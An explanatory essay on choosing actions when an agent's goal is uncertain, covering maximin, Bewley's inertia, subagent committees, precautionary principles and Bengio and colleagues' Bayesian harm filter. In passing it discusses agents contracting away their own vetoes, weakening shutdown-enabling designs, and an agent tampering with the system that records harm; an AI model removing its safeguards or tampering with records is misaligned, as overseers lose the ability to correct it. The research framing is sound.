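In their example, an expert takes the top of two routes. The top route scores 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, while the bottom route scores 90 under both. With ε = 25, both reward functions stay in the set, and maximin picks the bottom route. Apprenticeship learning, an older method, requires the agent to do at least as well as the expert under every reward function, so it picks the top route. Here too, the methods differ because they set zero at different points. If the expert's route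 is set to zero under each reward function, the bottom route scores −10 and 20, and maximin also picks the top route.

Huang and colleagues trained their agent on an expert's behaviour in a small map with four kinds of terrain, then put it in a larger map with a fifth. It avoided the fifth completely and otherwise used the terrains in much the same proportions as the expert. They say the method in *Inverse Reward Design* may be too pessimistic because it takes the minimum reward separately for each step or route, whereas theirs applies one worst-case reward function to the whole task. But their agent was just as strict about unseen terrain, because its reward weights could be anywhere between −1 and 1 and nothing the expert did ruled out −1 for the fifth terrain.

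They then used a simulated cart that balances a pole, with an unexplained blue block on the left of its track and a yellow one on the right. The first expert had worked only with the blue block and kept to the right. An agent that learned from this expert avoided both blocks. When the researchers added a second expert, who had worked only with the yellow block and had no trouble with it, the agent moved further to the right. The second expert had shown that yellow was harmless in a world that contained it, so the veto on yellow disappeared.

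*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) replaces the second expert with questions. The robot offers several reward functions, and a person picks the one that produces the best behaviour on each map. In the experiments, a program that knew the true reward weights answered in place of a person. Liampas added new features in each of six batches of maps, and the robot still reached optimal performance after about 40 updates of its beliefs. Until it was nearly certain of the weights, the cautious robot stayed close to its starting point and earned much less reward than it could have, although caution did make its results less variable. The loss shrank abruptly at about the time a planner that maximised the average reward also became optimal.

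Liampas compared the per-step minimum with a score equal to the average reward across interpretations minus a multiple of the variance. The variance rule with a multiple of 1 did best, but Liampas warns that a large multiple could lead the robot to do something harmful because it is certain of the result. Even a multiple of 1 can have this effect. Suppose one action scores −1 under both of two interpretations, and another scores 0 under one and 4 under the other. The second action is better under both, but its average is 2 and its variance is 4, for a total of −2. The first action's total is −1, so the robot picks it. Maximin never picks an action that scores lower than another under every interpretation.

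### From a veto to an adjustable penalty

By 2026, language models had become a major use for worst-case planning over rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores a language model's answers during training. Developers can train several reward models and treat them as an interpretation set. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the average, the minimum and the variance rule are all limits or approximations of one formula:

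score = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the interpretations, weighted by their probabilities, and r is the reward under each. (This β measures tolerance of uncertainty and has nothing to do with Alice's skill.) As β grows, the score approaches the average reward, and as it shrinks towards zero, the score approaches the minimum.

Action A from the earlier table, with scores of 8, −2 and 3, illustrates how the veto weakens.

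| β | Score of A if u₁ has 98 percent and the others 1 percent each | Score of A if all three are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (minimum) | −2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | −1.54 | −1.89 |
| 1 | 2.59 | −0.91 |
| 10 | 7.77 | 2.18 |
| Very large (average) | 7.85 | 3 |

Waiting always scores 0. When u₁ has 98 percent of the probability, the agent prefers A to waiting once β exceeds about 0.43. An interpretation with 1 percent of the probability can still block an action, but only if the action scores badly enough under it. The drawback is that the designer has to supply probabilities.

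Hahami and colleagues make a theoretical argument, but they use it to explain an earlier finding that the minimum can do worse than the average when the reward models are few or closely correlated. Their explanation is that the minimum discards all but one score. They recommend the variance rule as a default for small sets, although they note that when β is small it can give a score below the lowest that any reward model assigned. They also cite a 2026 method that has a stronger language model judge cases with high uncertainty.

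Paralysis from tied scores is less of a problem in this setting because training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage of training. If all answers have the same worst score, the best policy under the penalty is to answer exactly as the reference model would. The default is then ordinary behaviour, much like the training-map reference in Lavaland.

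The zero point still matters. Comparisons between answers to the same question determine only the differences between their scores, so each reward model's zero is arbitrary. In the formula of Hahami and colleagues, lowering all of one reward model's scores by a constant k has the same effect on the ranking of answers as multiplying that model's probability by exp(k/β) and rescaling. Lowering its scores by 2.3 points when β = 1, or by 0.23 when β = 0.1, gives it ten times as much weight relative to the others.

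## Whether doing nothing is exempt from the veto

A robot that uses its starting cell as the zero point stays there when its reward functions disagree strongly, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought it should. But if neither of two actions is better under every interpretation, agreement among interpretations can't justify staying, and the agent needs a further assumption to conclude that it should. The economist Truman Bewley defended that assumption as a response to uncertainty. A dispute about environmental regulation suggests that the assumption can be a mistake, because doing nothing can be as dangerous as acting.

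### A ticket that the agent neither buys nor sells

Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, builds on Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. His agent has one utility function u but a whole set Π of probability distributions, and it follows two separate assumptions:

- Unanimity: the agent prefers f to g if and only if E_π[u(f)] > E_π[u(g)] for every π in Π.
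- Inertia: the agent leaves the status quo only for an option that it prefers to the status quo.

Suppose a ticket pays 100 if some event occurs, the agent's probabilities p for the event range from 0.4 to 0.6, and utility is money. Buying the ticket at price x has an expected gain of 100p − x, which is positive for every p in the range only if x is below 40. Selling such a ticket means receiving x now and owing 100 if the event occurs. The expected gain is x − 100p, which is positive for every p in the range only if x is above 60. At any price from 40 to 60, the agent does nothing.

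Adding a probability judgment of 0.5 changes nothing because it lies between the two extremes, like the middle target in the corridor. Adding a single judgment of 0.7 would raise the selling threshold to 70.

Without inertia, the agent could make trades that together are certain to lose money. If it owned the ticket, the agent might sell it for 45 and later buy it back for 55, because unanimity ranks neither trade above or below refusing. It would end up with the same ticket and 10 less. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), which applies the theory to central banks, explains that Bewley introduced inertia to prevent such inconsistent sequences of choices. With inertia, the agent refuses both trades.

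The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's choices depend on where it starts. If it owns a ticket, it won't sell it for 50, but if it doesn't own one, it won't pay 50 for it. A maximin agent values the ticket at 40, its worst expected payoff, in both cases, so it would sell at 50 and would not buy at that price. When the status quo is a gamble, a maximin agent can therefore give it up where an agent following Bewley's rule would keep it.

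*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) describes an even stricter agent, which leaves the status quo only if the new option's worst expected utility is higher than the old option's best. If it is offered an identical ticket plus 5 in exchange for its own, it refuses, because the new bundle might be worth only 45 and the old ticket might be worth 60. Bewley's agent accepts because it gains 5 under every probability. An agent with several interpretations of its goal should compare options in Bewley's way, one interpretation at a time. Otherwise, it may reject an option that is better under every interpretation.

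An agent that judges offers one at a time can also miss a certain profit. Suppose someone offers it two tickets for 45 each, one that pays 100 if the event occurs and one that pays 100 if it does not. Each is worth between 40 and 60, so the agent refuses both, even though together they cost 90 and always pay 100. Buying one ticket first doesn't help, because the second still gains or loses money depending on the probability. The agent will buy the pair only if it considers them as a single purchase.

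*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* presents the status quo's privilege as a form of caution, on the grounds that there is no reason to make a change if you can't tell whether it would help. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, suggest that a default can also carry information. An employee who knows little about pensions might do well to accept the pre-filled contribution on the form, if well-meaning administrators chose it because it suits most people. They add that imitating others in this way can lead a whole group to a poor choice.

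### Committees that keep whatever they have

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth applies the same structure to goals instead of probabilities. A committee orders pizza, and any change to the order needs everyone's agreement. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. The first blocks a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the second blocks the reverse. Wentworth stresses that the committee is not indifferent between the two pizzas, since an indifferent agent would swap freely and this committee wants to keep whichever pizza it has.

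He argues that such committees can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The number of members in the smallest committee that can represent the preferences is called their order dimension, and for the pizzas it is two. So a veto doesn't always make an agent's behaviour irrational, at least by the standard that an agent shouldn't pay to end up back where it started.

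The argument assumes that the committee already has a pizza. A commenter asked what it would do if it had neither pepperoni nor mushroom and had to choose between them. Wentworth replied that the choice depends on internal workings that the committee's preferences don't capture. The commenter also asked how close the agent has to get to the mushroom pizza before it counts as having it. An agent that changes its world model can face the same difficulty, since the new model may not make clear which action counts as carrying on as before.

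Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable these committees are. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell give an example in which both members gain by giving up some vetoes in advance. Three of the toppings have these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John blocks a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they don't know which of these two offers will come, and each is equally likely. If both promise not to veto, David gains 2 from the first change and loses 1 from the second, while John loses 1 from the first and gains 2 from the second. On average, each gains half a point.

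The promise could hurt David if the second offer were more likely than the first. With chances of 1/4 for the first and 3/4 for the second, he would lose a quarter of a point on average. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. If David's promise takes effect with probability 1/3, both changes happen equally often, and each member gains a quarter of a point on average. Overall, the contract replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, which both members prefer.

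This is the same problem as with the two tickets. The unanimity rule would approve the contract if the agent applied it to whole policies, because the contract has a higher expected score under both utility functions. But the rule blocks the trades that produce the gain when the agent applies it to each change separately. Such a committee would come to maximise a single utility function by adopting contracts like this one. Wentworth and Lorell regard this as bad news for Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build agents that let people switch them off. It should also concern a designer who relies on a veto, since a capable agent may find a reason to remove it.

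They acknowledge gaps in the argument. Members who disagree about which offers are likely may find no contract that suits both. The members also think ahead when they sign but not when they vote, which is odd, although it makes sense if a designer sets the agent's preferences in advance. The gain also requires at least three options, so an agent choosing once between two actions can't get it. Everyone must rank two of the options the same way, and the committee must be unable to rank the third against either.

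### When inaction is also a risk

Bewley's agent and Wentworth's committee are allowed to do nothing. The strong precautionary principle that Sunstein objects to has no such exemption, because it applies to inaction as strictly as to any action. One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. He reports that, in the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion might result in over a hundred deaths a year. The principle therefore seems to require a stricter limit.

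But a limit of 10 parts per billion would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the cost would drive people to private wells with even more arsenic. Spending on this scale may also cause deaths by making people poorer. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million spent, which would mean about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. He doesn't endorse any of these estimates, but the strong principle requires precautions even against unproven harms, so it counts against the old limit, the new limit and anything in between.

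Sunstein thinks people often escape this paralysis by exempting the status quo without noticing. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so suffering a new harm seems worse to them than missing an equal benefit. Many also assume that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human intervention. If he is right, inaction that seems cautious may sometimes be the result of bias.

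*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the principle as a rule that puts the burden of proof on firms, which must research the risks of their activities and show that those activities are safe. By default, an activity doesn't go ahead until the firm has met this burden. The rule works best when a firm proposes a new product. It is harder to apply to arsenic in drinking water, because much of that arsenic occurs naturally and nobody is proposing an activity that a regulator could decline to approve.

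### A pot on a lit stove

We can build the same conflict into an agent's goal. A household robot finds a pot on a lit stove and nobody in the kitchen. Its instructions have two possible interpretations, "leave the kitchen as it is" and "keep the house safe". The robot can wait or turn off the stove, and an action is acceptable if it scores at least 0.

| Action | Leave the kitchen as it is | Keep the house safe | Worst |
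|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Turn off the stove | −5 | 10 | −5 |

The first interpretation vetoes turning off the stove and the second vetoes waiting, so no action is permissible. This is Sunstein's paralysis. The robot's designer might try to fix it by exempting the default, so that waiting needs no approval. The robot would then have one permissible action, which is to wait, and the house may burn down.

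The exemption settles the dispute in favour of whichever interpretation the default satisfies, even though it looks neutral. When the default is to do nothing, the robot leaves the stove on, which satisfies "leave the kitchen as it is" and overrides the veto from "keep the house safe". The designer could equally have made "switch off unattended appliances" the default, and the robot would then turn off the stove despite the veto from "leave the kitchen as it is".

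The robot also keeps waiting if the default is the benchmark, because turning off the stove scores −5 under the first interpretation and waiting scores 10. With this benchmark, an interpretation that gives the default its lowest score can never veto anything, because every other action scores at least as well. "Keep the house safe" gives waiting its lowest score, so the designer could delete it without changing what the robot may do, even though it is the interpretation that accounts for the danger.

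The two ways of protecting the default give different results if the robot can also fetch a fire extinguisher. Suppose this scores 10 under the first interpretation, since it leaves the kitchen alone, and −20 under the second, "Keep the house safe", since a fire might still start. Fetching the extinguisher is at least as good as waiting under both interpretations, so the benchmark version permits it. The version with a threshold of 0 and an exemption for waiting forbids it because −20 is below the threshold. That leaves the robot with waiting, which scores much worse under the second interpretation.

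It also isn't obvious what counts as doing nothing. If the robot waits, it stays still and the knob stays where it is, but the kitchen changes once the pot boils dry. If "leave the kitchen as it is" refers to the state of the room an hour from now, it may rule out waiting too. Armstrong's bias towards the status quo, which protected present values rather than the present state of the world, raised a similar question about what the agent should preserve.

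Gilboa and Wang's point about information gives the robot some reason to leave the stove on, since somebody lit it and may want the soup to simmer. That reason weakens the longer the kitchen is empty, because perhaps no one decided to leave the pot unattended.

Reversibility favours turning the stove off, because the owner can relight it but can't undo a fire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes quasi-option value, the extra value we should give to options we can undo if we expect to learn more later. Doing nothing is often the easiest option to reverse, which may be why people confuse the default with the reversible option, but here it is harder to reverse than acting. The encyclopedia makes the same point about greenhouse gases, which build up and stay in the atmosphere while governments wait.

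### Replies to Sunstein

The most direct reply to Sunstein is that he attacks an unusually strict version of the principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of action and inaction are about equal. But most official versions mention serious or irreversible harm, and judging from history, the two risks are seldom about equal.

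Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, agrees that the principle can guide decisions but finds several common defences of it inadequate. One defence requires a minimum amount of evidence of harm before the principle applies. This fails whenever the evidence that the precaution causes harm also meets that minimum. Another considers only the danger prominent in the context. Doctors who give antibiotics before surgery would then count infection as a risk but ignore the spread of resistant bacteria, and Steel sees no justification for leaving out a plausible and serious harm. A third holds that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But regulating is an action, so the harms it causes would count for more than the harms it prevents.

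Steel's own solution is to have an adjustable principle with three parts: how serious the harm must be, how much evidence there must be, and what precaution follows. He then requires the precaution to be proportionate, which involves two conditions:

- Consistency: the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass this test, the less costly is better.

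Boyer's (2019) *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015* quotes a version of the precautionary principle that Steel favours. It calls for phasing out or significantly restricting an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to a catastrophe. Steel's main example is climate change, which could severely harm many millions of people. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* assessment of his book, he argues that a carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, which is a cost but not a catastrophe. The principle therefore recommends the tax without also recommending against it.

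The same reasoning works for the stove. Leaving it on could burn down the house, while turning it off could at worst spoil dinner, so turning it off is a consistent precaution. Efficiency then rules out anything more drastic, such as cutting off the whole building's gas. In the table, Steel's method amounts to lowering the threshold until it separates catastrophes from lesser harms. At a threshold of −50, turning off the stove passes under both interpretations and waiting fails.

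A threshold above −5 would permit neither action, and one at or below −100 would permit both. If the designer sets the threshold as high as possible while still permitting something, only the maximin action is permitted (or several, if they tie). *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020), which connects the unanimity rule to the precautionary principle, also uses maximin to complete the rankings that unanimity leaves incomplete. Sunstein replies to the suggestion that the precautionary principle is really maximin by saying that, if so, we should discuss maximin directly. He adds that planning for worst cases diverts resources to the least understood risks, when it might be better to learn more about them.

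Steel's conditions don't always agree with maximin, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by Hansson of a lake that seems to be dying. People can add iron acetate, which harms animals that drink the water, or do nothing. Scientists hold three opinions about what will happen. If the death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to animals −5, the scores are:

| Action | Only iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
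|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst score is −12 and the iron's is −17. Minimax regret favours the iron, whose largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Steel's preferred wording also supports the iron when it is applied to inaction as well as to activities. Doing nothing might deprive the lake of its only chance of survival, whereas the iron doesn't kill the lake under any of the opinions. In the last column, maximin counts the lake's death against the iron even though the lake would also have died without it.

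Consistency gives no guidance when acting and doing nothing could both be catastrophic. Suppose the stove is the only source of heat in a mountain cabin in winter, and someone inside has hypothermia. Turning it off could kill that person and leaving it on could start a fire, so the same version of the principle recommends against both. The designer can adjust the principle, for example by requiring stronger evidence, so that only one danger may still qualify, but the outcome then depends on the adjustment. Boyer says Steel offers a family of versions rather than a decision rule that anyone could apply without discussion or value judgments.

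Defining "catastrophe" is even harder for an agent that is unsure of its goal. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the question of how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The robot has to compare a fire, which is terrible under one interpretation, with meddling in the kitchen, which might be equally terrible under another. Steel's conditions restore guidance only if the designer can say which is worse across interpretations, and the scores in the table assume an answer. The unanimity rule with the default as its benchmark has the advantage of not needing such comparisons, but it avoids them by privileging the default.

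Steel and Bewley disagree most directly about inertia. Steel also adopts a "meta-precautionary principle", under which regulators should not use uncertainty as a reason to leave a serious environmental threat alone, and should avoid decision rules that uncertainty can paralyse. Under inertia, uncertainty is a reason to do nothing, because a wider range of probabilities makes Bewley's agent less likely to act.

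Steel supports his view with historical cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found many in which delay led to serious and lasting harm, whereas supposedly excessive precautions were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is good evidence about regulators, whose inaction lets other people's dangerous activities continue. It is weaker evidence about capable artificial agents, whose own activity may be the main danger, as Marklund and colleagues argued. It therefore applies better to a robot that does nothing about the stove than to one considering whether to rebuild the kitchen.

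### Incomparable instead of forbidden

Unanimity doesn't require a default. In 2025, effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, debated a version without one. The argument for it starts from unawareness, meaning that anyone trying to improve the distant future will fail to think of many important consequences and can describe others only roughly. No single probability distribution seems justified, so the proposal evaluates each strategy under many, and counts one strategy as better than another only if it has a higher expected value under all of them.

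Supporters argue that for the distant future the set is so wide that no strategy passes this test against any other, including doing nothing. They conclude that impartial concern for overall consequences gives us no reason to choose one strategy over another. Nothing is forbidden, however, and people may still choose on other grounds, such as their duties to those around them. The robot at the stove would no longer be paralysed, but it would be as free to wait as to turn the stove off, so the house would still be at risk.

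Without a default, inaction can be the only option the rule excludes. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 under each of two probability distributions, strategy A scores 1 under both, and strategy B scores 5 under one and −1 under the other. A beats doing nothing under both distributions, so the rule excludes doing nothing. B is still permissible, even though it doesn't beat doing nothing under both, because A doesn't beat B under both. Bewley's agent would move from doing nothing to A and stay there.

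Critics object that the test is too abrupt. A strategy might do far better than another under almost every distribution and still not count as better because of a single exception at the edge of the set. It may be unclear whether that distribution belongs in the set, so a small, arbitrary change to the boundary could turn "incomparable" into "clearly better". An alternative test compares the midpoints of the two ranges of expected value. In the stove example, if we treat the interpretations like distributions and accept their common scale, the midpoints are −45 for waiting and 2.5 for turning it off.

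Under the midpoint rule, adding the same unrelated consequence to two strategies can reverse their ranking. Suppose strategy A has expected values of 4, 0 and 0 under three distributions, and B has a value of 1 under each. The midpoints are 2 and 1, so A ranks higher. If both strategies also have a consequence worth 0, 10 and −10 under those distributions, A's values become 4, 10 and −10, with a midpoint of 0, and B's become 1, 11 and −9, with a midpoint of 1. B then ranks higher. Defenders of unanimity regard such reversals as a serious flaw. Critics reply that the flaw may be worth accepting if the alternative is letting one extreme distribution cancel the evidence from all the others.

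## A safety filter that consults every plausible theory

A designer can partly answer the critics of unanimity by giving a veto only to theories that are probable enough given the evidence. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a safety filter that works this way, and they test the effect of changing the setting that controls how many theories get a veto.

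The argument for the filter starts with an imaginary committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Each member estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. If nine of ten members say zero and the tenth says 50 percent, the average is 5 percent, which is ten times too low if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate can't be lower than the correct member's, so a committee that relies on it never underestimates the danger. But real theories aren't equally credible, so the filter also has to account for how probable each one is.

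### Which theories get a veto

The filter ranks theories from most to least probable, given the data so far. A theory counts if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it:

theory n counts if and only if P(n) ≥ α · [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(n)].

The filter rejects an action if its probability of harm is above a threshold C under any plausible theory. This is the same unanimity rule, where the plausible theories are the interpretation set and an action is acceptable under a theory if its probability of harm is at most C.

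The setting α limits how many theories can veto an action. Every theory ranked above theory n is at least as probable as theory n, so the sum in brackets is at least n · P(n). Theory n can therefore count only if n ≤ 1/α. At most 10 theories count when α = 0.1, and at most 100 when α = 0.01. If all theories are equally probable, as they are under a uniform prior before any data arrive, the sum is exactly n · P(n). Then exactly 10 or 100 theories count, provided there are that many, and the way the filter breaks ties determines which ones.

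The most probable theory always counts. Whether another theory counts depends on how much less probable it is. In the earlier table, u₂ could block action A even when the agent was 98 percent sure of u₁ and gave u₂ and u₃ 1 percent each. With α = 0.1, only u₁ counts, so A passes. With α = 0.01, all three count, so u₂ can block A again.

Splitting a theory into near-copies can remove its veto under this rule. Suppose two theories have probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, and α = 0.01, so both count. If the designer instead enters the second theory as 100 slightly different versions, each with a probability of 0.3 percent, none of them reaches 1 percent of the running total. The filter then ignores an objection that has a 30 percent chance of being right.

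### The price of a guarantee

The filter never underestimates harm as long as the true theory counts. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory counts at every step if

α < δ · P(true theory),

where P(true theory) is its prior probability, before any data. The proof looks at 1 divided by the true theory's current probability. If the true theory generates the data, this quantity doesn't rise on average, so it behaves like the price of a share that offers no expected profit. Such a share has at most a 5 percent chance of ever rising twentyfold, because otherwise people could profit on average by buying it and selling at that point. The true theory therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior probability. As long as its probability stays above α, it counts, because the sum in brackets is never more than 1.

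A designer usually can't check this condition, because it depends on the prior probability of a theory that nobody has identified. A uniform prior solves the problem if the true theory is in the set, because it gives every theory the same probability. For 1,024 theories, the guarantee is as follows.

| α | Theories that count at the start | Guaranteed chance of never underestimating harm |
|---|---|---|
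| 0.1 | 10 | none |
| 0.01 | 100 | none |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.0005 | 1,024 | about 49 percent |
| 0.00005 | 1,024 | about 95 percent |

With N equally probable theories, any guarantee requires α to be below 1/N, and at that setting the filter consults all N theories. The designer therefore can't have both the guarantee and a short list of vetoes at the start. The list can shrink later, but only if the agent collects evidence.

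### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the filter on a ten-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of ten arms and receives a random reward. There are ten possible features, and each arm has a random selection of them, which the agent can see. A random selection of the features is worth one point each and the rest are worth nothing, but the agent doesn't know which features are worth a point. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities is a theory. The reward for a pull is the arm's total points plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

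If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. The threshold equals the average reward of the best arm, so that arm explodes on half of all pulls. An arm whose average is one point lower explodes on 16 percent of pulls, and an arm two points lower on 2.3 percent. The agent tends to choose arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls and ends early if the filter rejects every arm.

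The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each filter at several values of C. For comparison, they included a filter that averages the probability of harm over all theories and one that uses the true theory.

| Filter | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | None at low C, fairly many at C = 0.1 | Somewhat higher than with averaging at higher C |
| Averages over theories | None at low C, slightly more than with the true theory at higher C | Somewhat lower than with the true theory at higher C |
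| Veto, α near 1 | Many, often early | Low |
| Veto, middling α | Similar to averaging | Similar to averaging |
| Veto, α near 0 | Few | Low, even at higher C |

When α is near 1, little more than the most probable theory can block an action, so the filter rarely rejects anything and the agent dies before it can earn much. When α is near 0, the filter rejects almost all arms, and the agent survives but earns little.

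Even the filter that uses the true explosion probabilities allows many deaths at C = 0.1, because C limits only the risk of a single pull. It allows an arm with a 2.3 percent chance of exploding per pull, but pulling that arm 25 times kills the agent 44 percent of the time. If every pull had a 10 percent chance of exploding, the agent would die 93 percent of the time.

### Why harmless arms look dangerous

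Suppose the explosion threshold is 4, and the filter is given this threshold and consults all 1,024 theories. One arm has five features, two of which are really worth a point each, so its true chance of exploding is 2.3 percent. But under one of the theories, all five features are worth a point each, so the arm's average reward is 5 and it explodes on 84 percent of pulls. The filter therefore rejects the arm even at C = 0.5. At C = 0.1, it rejects any arm with three or more features, which is about 95 percent of random arms.

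Each arm can be harmful under a different theory, as in the table of A, B and C. Raising C helps little when the probability of harm is 84 percent under the worst theory.

In a further test, Bengio and colleagues let an agent pull arms at random, without rejections or deaths, and compared the filter's estimates with the true probabilities. When α was large, the filter usually underestimated the danger of the most dangerous arm. It still overestimated harm much more often than the guarantee requires, because it overestimated the danger of safer arms. An estimate for an arm that almost never explodes can hardly be too low. A high rate of overestimation is therefore poor evidence that a filter will stop the most dangerous actions.

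Evidence should gradually rule out false theories that wrongly mark arms as harmful. If a rival theory is wrong by one point about every arm the agent pulls, its probability falls below α times that of the true theory after about 2 · ln(1/α) pulls. That is about 9 pulls for α = 0.01 and 20 for α = 0.00005, the setting with a 95 percent guarantee. An episode has only 25 pulls. If the filter rejects every arm at the start, the agent never pulls one and so never gets the evidence it needs to rule out the false theories.

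The experiment's conditions are also unusually favorable to averaging. Each episode draws the true theory from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so the average is well calibrated over many episodes. A veto is most useful when the prior is misleading and the correct theory is in a small minority. The results therefore show the drawbacks of extreme caution, but not whether averaging would do as well with a poor prior.

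Bengio and colleagues also tested a simpler filter. It multiplies each theory's probability by the harm the theory predicts, then uses the estimate from the theory with the highest product. With enough independent observations, this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm. A bandit's observations aren't independent, because the agent's earlier results influence which arms it pulls. In the experiment, this filter was about as cautious as the veto with low α. At the start, when all theories are equally probable, it selects the one that predicts the most harm.

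### Suspicions that evidence can't remove

Limiting overcaution is the first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list. They want a filter that doesn't underestimate harm but doesn't massively overestimate it either. Bengio's blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* also lists this problem first.

More data may not solve the problem, because a simple theory can fit a large dataset and still be wrong about actions that nobody has tried. Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of 60 percent, and another theory with 1 percent makes the same predictions except that it considers one untried action disastrous. No observation of other actions can separate them. Even after the data rule out every other theory, the second theory keeps a probability of 1.6 percent, so it can block the action forever at α = 0.01 but not at α = 0.02. The higher setting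 also satisfies the condition for a 95 percent guarantee, since 0.02 is below 0.05 · 0.6, but to confirm this the designer would have to know the true theory's prior probability.

Liaw and Plaut limit how much an agent gives up by being cautious, but in their setting the agent survives the losses it learns from. In the exploding bandit, the agent dies the first time it takes an action that a theory correctly predicts is unsafe. A mentor who demonstrates safe actions could supply some of the missing evidence without that risk.

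### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Bengio and colleagues use the same set of probabilities to represent uncertainty about both the facts and what "harm" means. People may describe harm in ordinary language, and each theory can combine a view of how the world works with one reading of that description. Bengio suggests a probability distribution over formal interpretations, partly because asking people to label large numbers of situations seems impractical.

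The filter then applies directly to uncertain goals. For example, two theories might both predict that knocking over the vase will break it, but broken vases are harmful under only one of them. If the filter consults that theory, and the theory gives the breakage a probability above C, the robot has to leave the vase alone.

Data can resolve doubt about the physics without resolving doubt about what "harm" means. If the agent's records show whether harm occurred, they can favour one reading of "harm" over another. If they show only what physically happened, two theories with the same physics but different readings of harm predict the records equally well, so their relative probabilities never change. With four equally probable readings and no doubt left about the physics, each reading keeps a permanent veto for any α up to 0.25, which is the same problem as with the lava weights.

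Uncertainty about the world can also make the filter ignore a less likely reading of the goal. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable physical theories and two readings of "harm", with probabilities of 95 and 5 percent. With α = 0.01, the filter consults 100 combinations of theory and reading, all of which use the first reading because each combination with the second is far less probable. Once experiments have identified the correct physical theory, the combination with the second reading has a probability of 5 percent, so the filter consults it too and it can block actions. The agent can therefore become more cautious about its goal by learning physics, without learning anything about what people want.

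An example from Bengio and colleagues shows why a designer might still want such a veto. The readings "harm has occurred" and "harm has been recorded" agree as long as the recording system works. If the agent tampers with that system, the records will support the second reading, which is wrong. The filter therefore has to block the tampering beforehand, on the basis of the first reading. It can do so if it consults that reading and tampering is harmful under it, but a filter that averaged the readings might give the first too little weight.

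### Comparing an answer with silence

A filter with a fixed threshold can also reject every action because the situation is already dangerous. If a patient has a 20 percent chance of dying whatever a medical system answers, every answer fails at C = 0.1. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid this by comparing each answer with saying nothing. Their system estimates the probability that statements are true, and a filter decides whether to release each estimate. People choose a harmful event H, and the filter withholds an answer if

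logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld) ≥ θ,

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. (The paper calls this threshold α, but it has nothing to do with the α above.) The filter treats a negative difference as zero.

Releasing an answer that raises the patient's risk from 20 to 20.1 percent adds only 0.006 to the log-odds, so it passes at θ = 0.1. An answer that lowers the risk also passes. The comparison removes one form of paralysis, in which a danger blocks the agent even though the agent's choice hardly affects it. The death of Hansson's lake is such a danger in the column where the lake dies anyway.

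Comparing a pull with stopping doesn't solve the exploding bandit problem. Stopping has no risk of explosion, so the comparison still counts the pull's full predicted danger. If the worst theory overestimates that danger, the comparison does too.

Bengio and colleagues reduce the influence of the worst theory by averaging over readings to get a single probability of harm, instead of giving each reading a veto. A reading under which an answer is hazardous still pushes the filter towards withholding it, by an amount that depends on the existing risk. Suppose that under a reading with 1 percent of the probability, releasing an answer makes the chance of harm 50 percent, while under the other readings releasing it changes nothing. If the chance of harm is otherwise 0.1 percent, this reading adds 1.8 to the log-odds of harm, which is probably enough to block the answer. If the chance is otherwise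 20 percent, it adds only 0.02.

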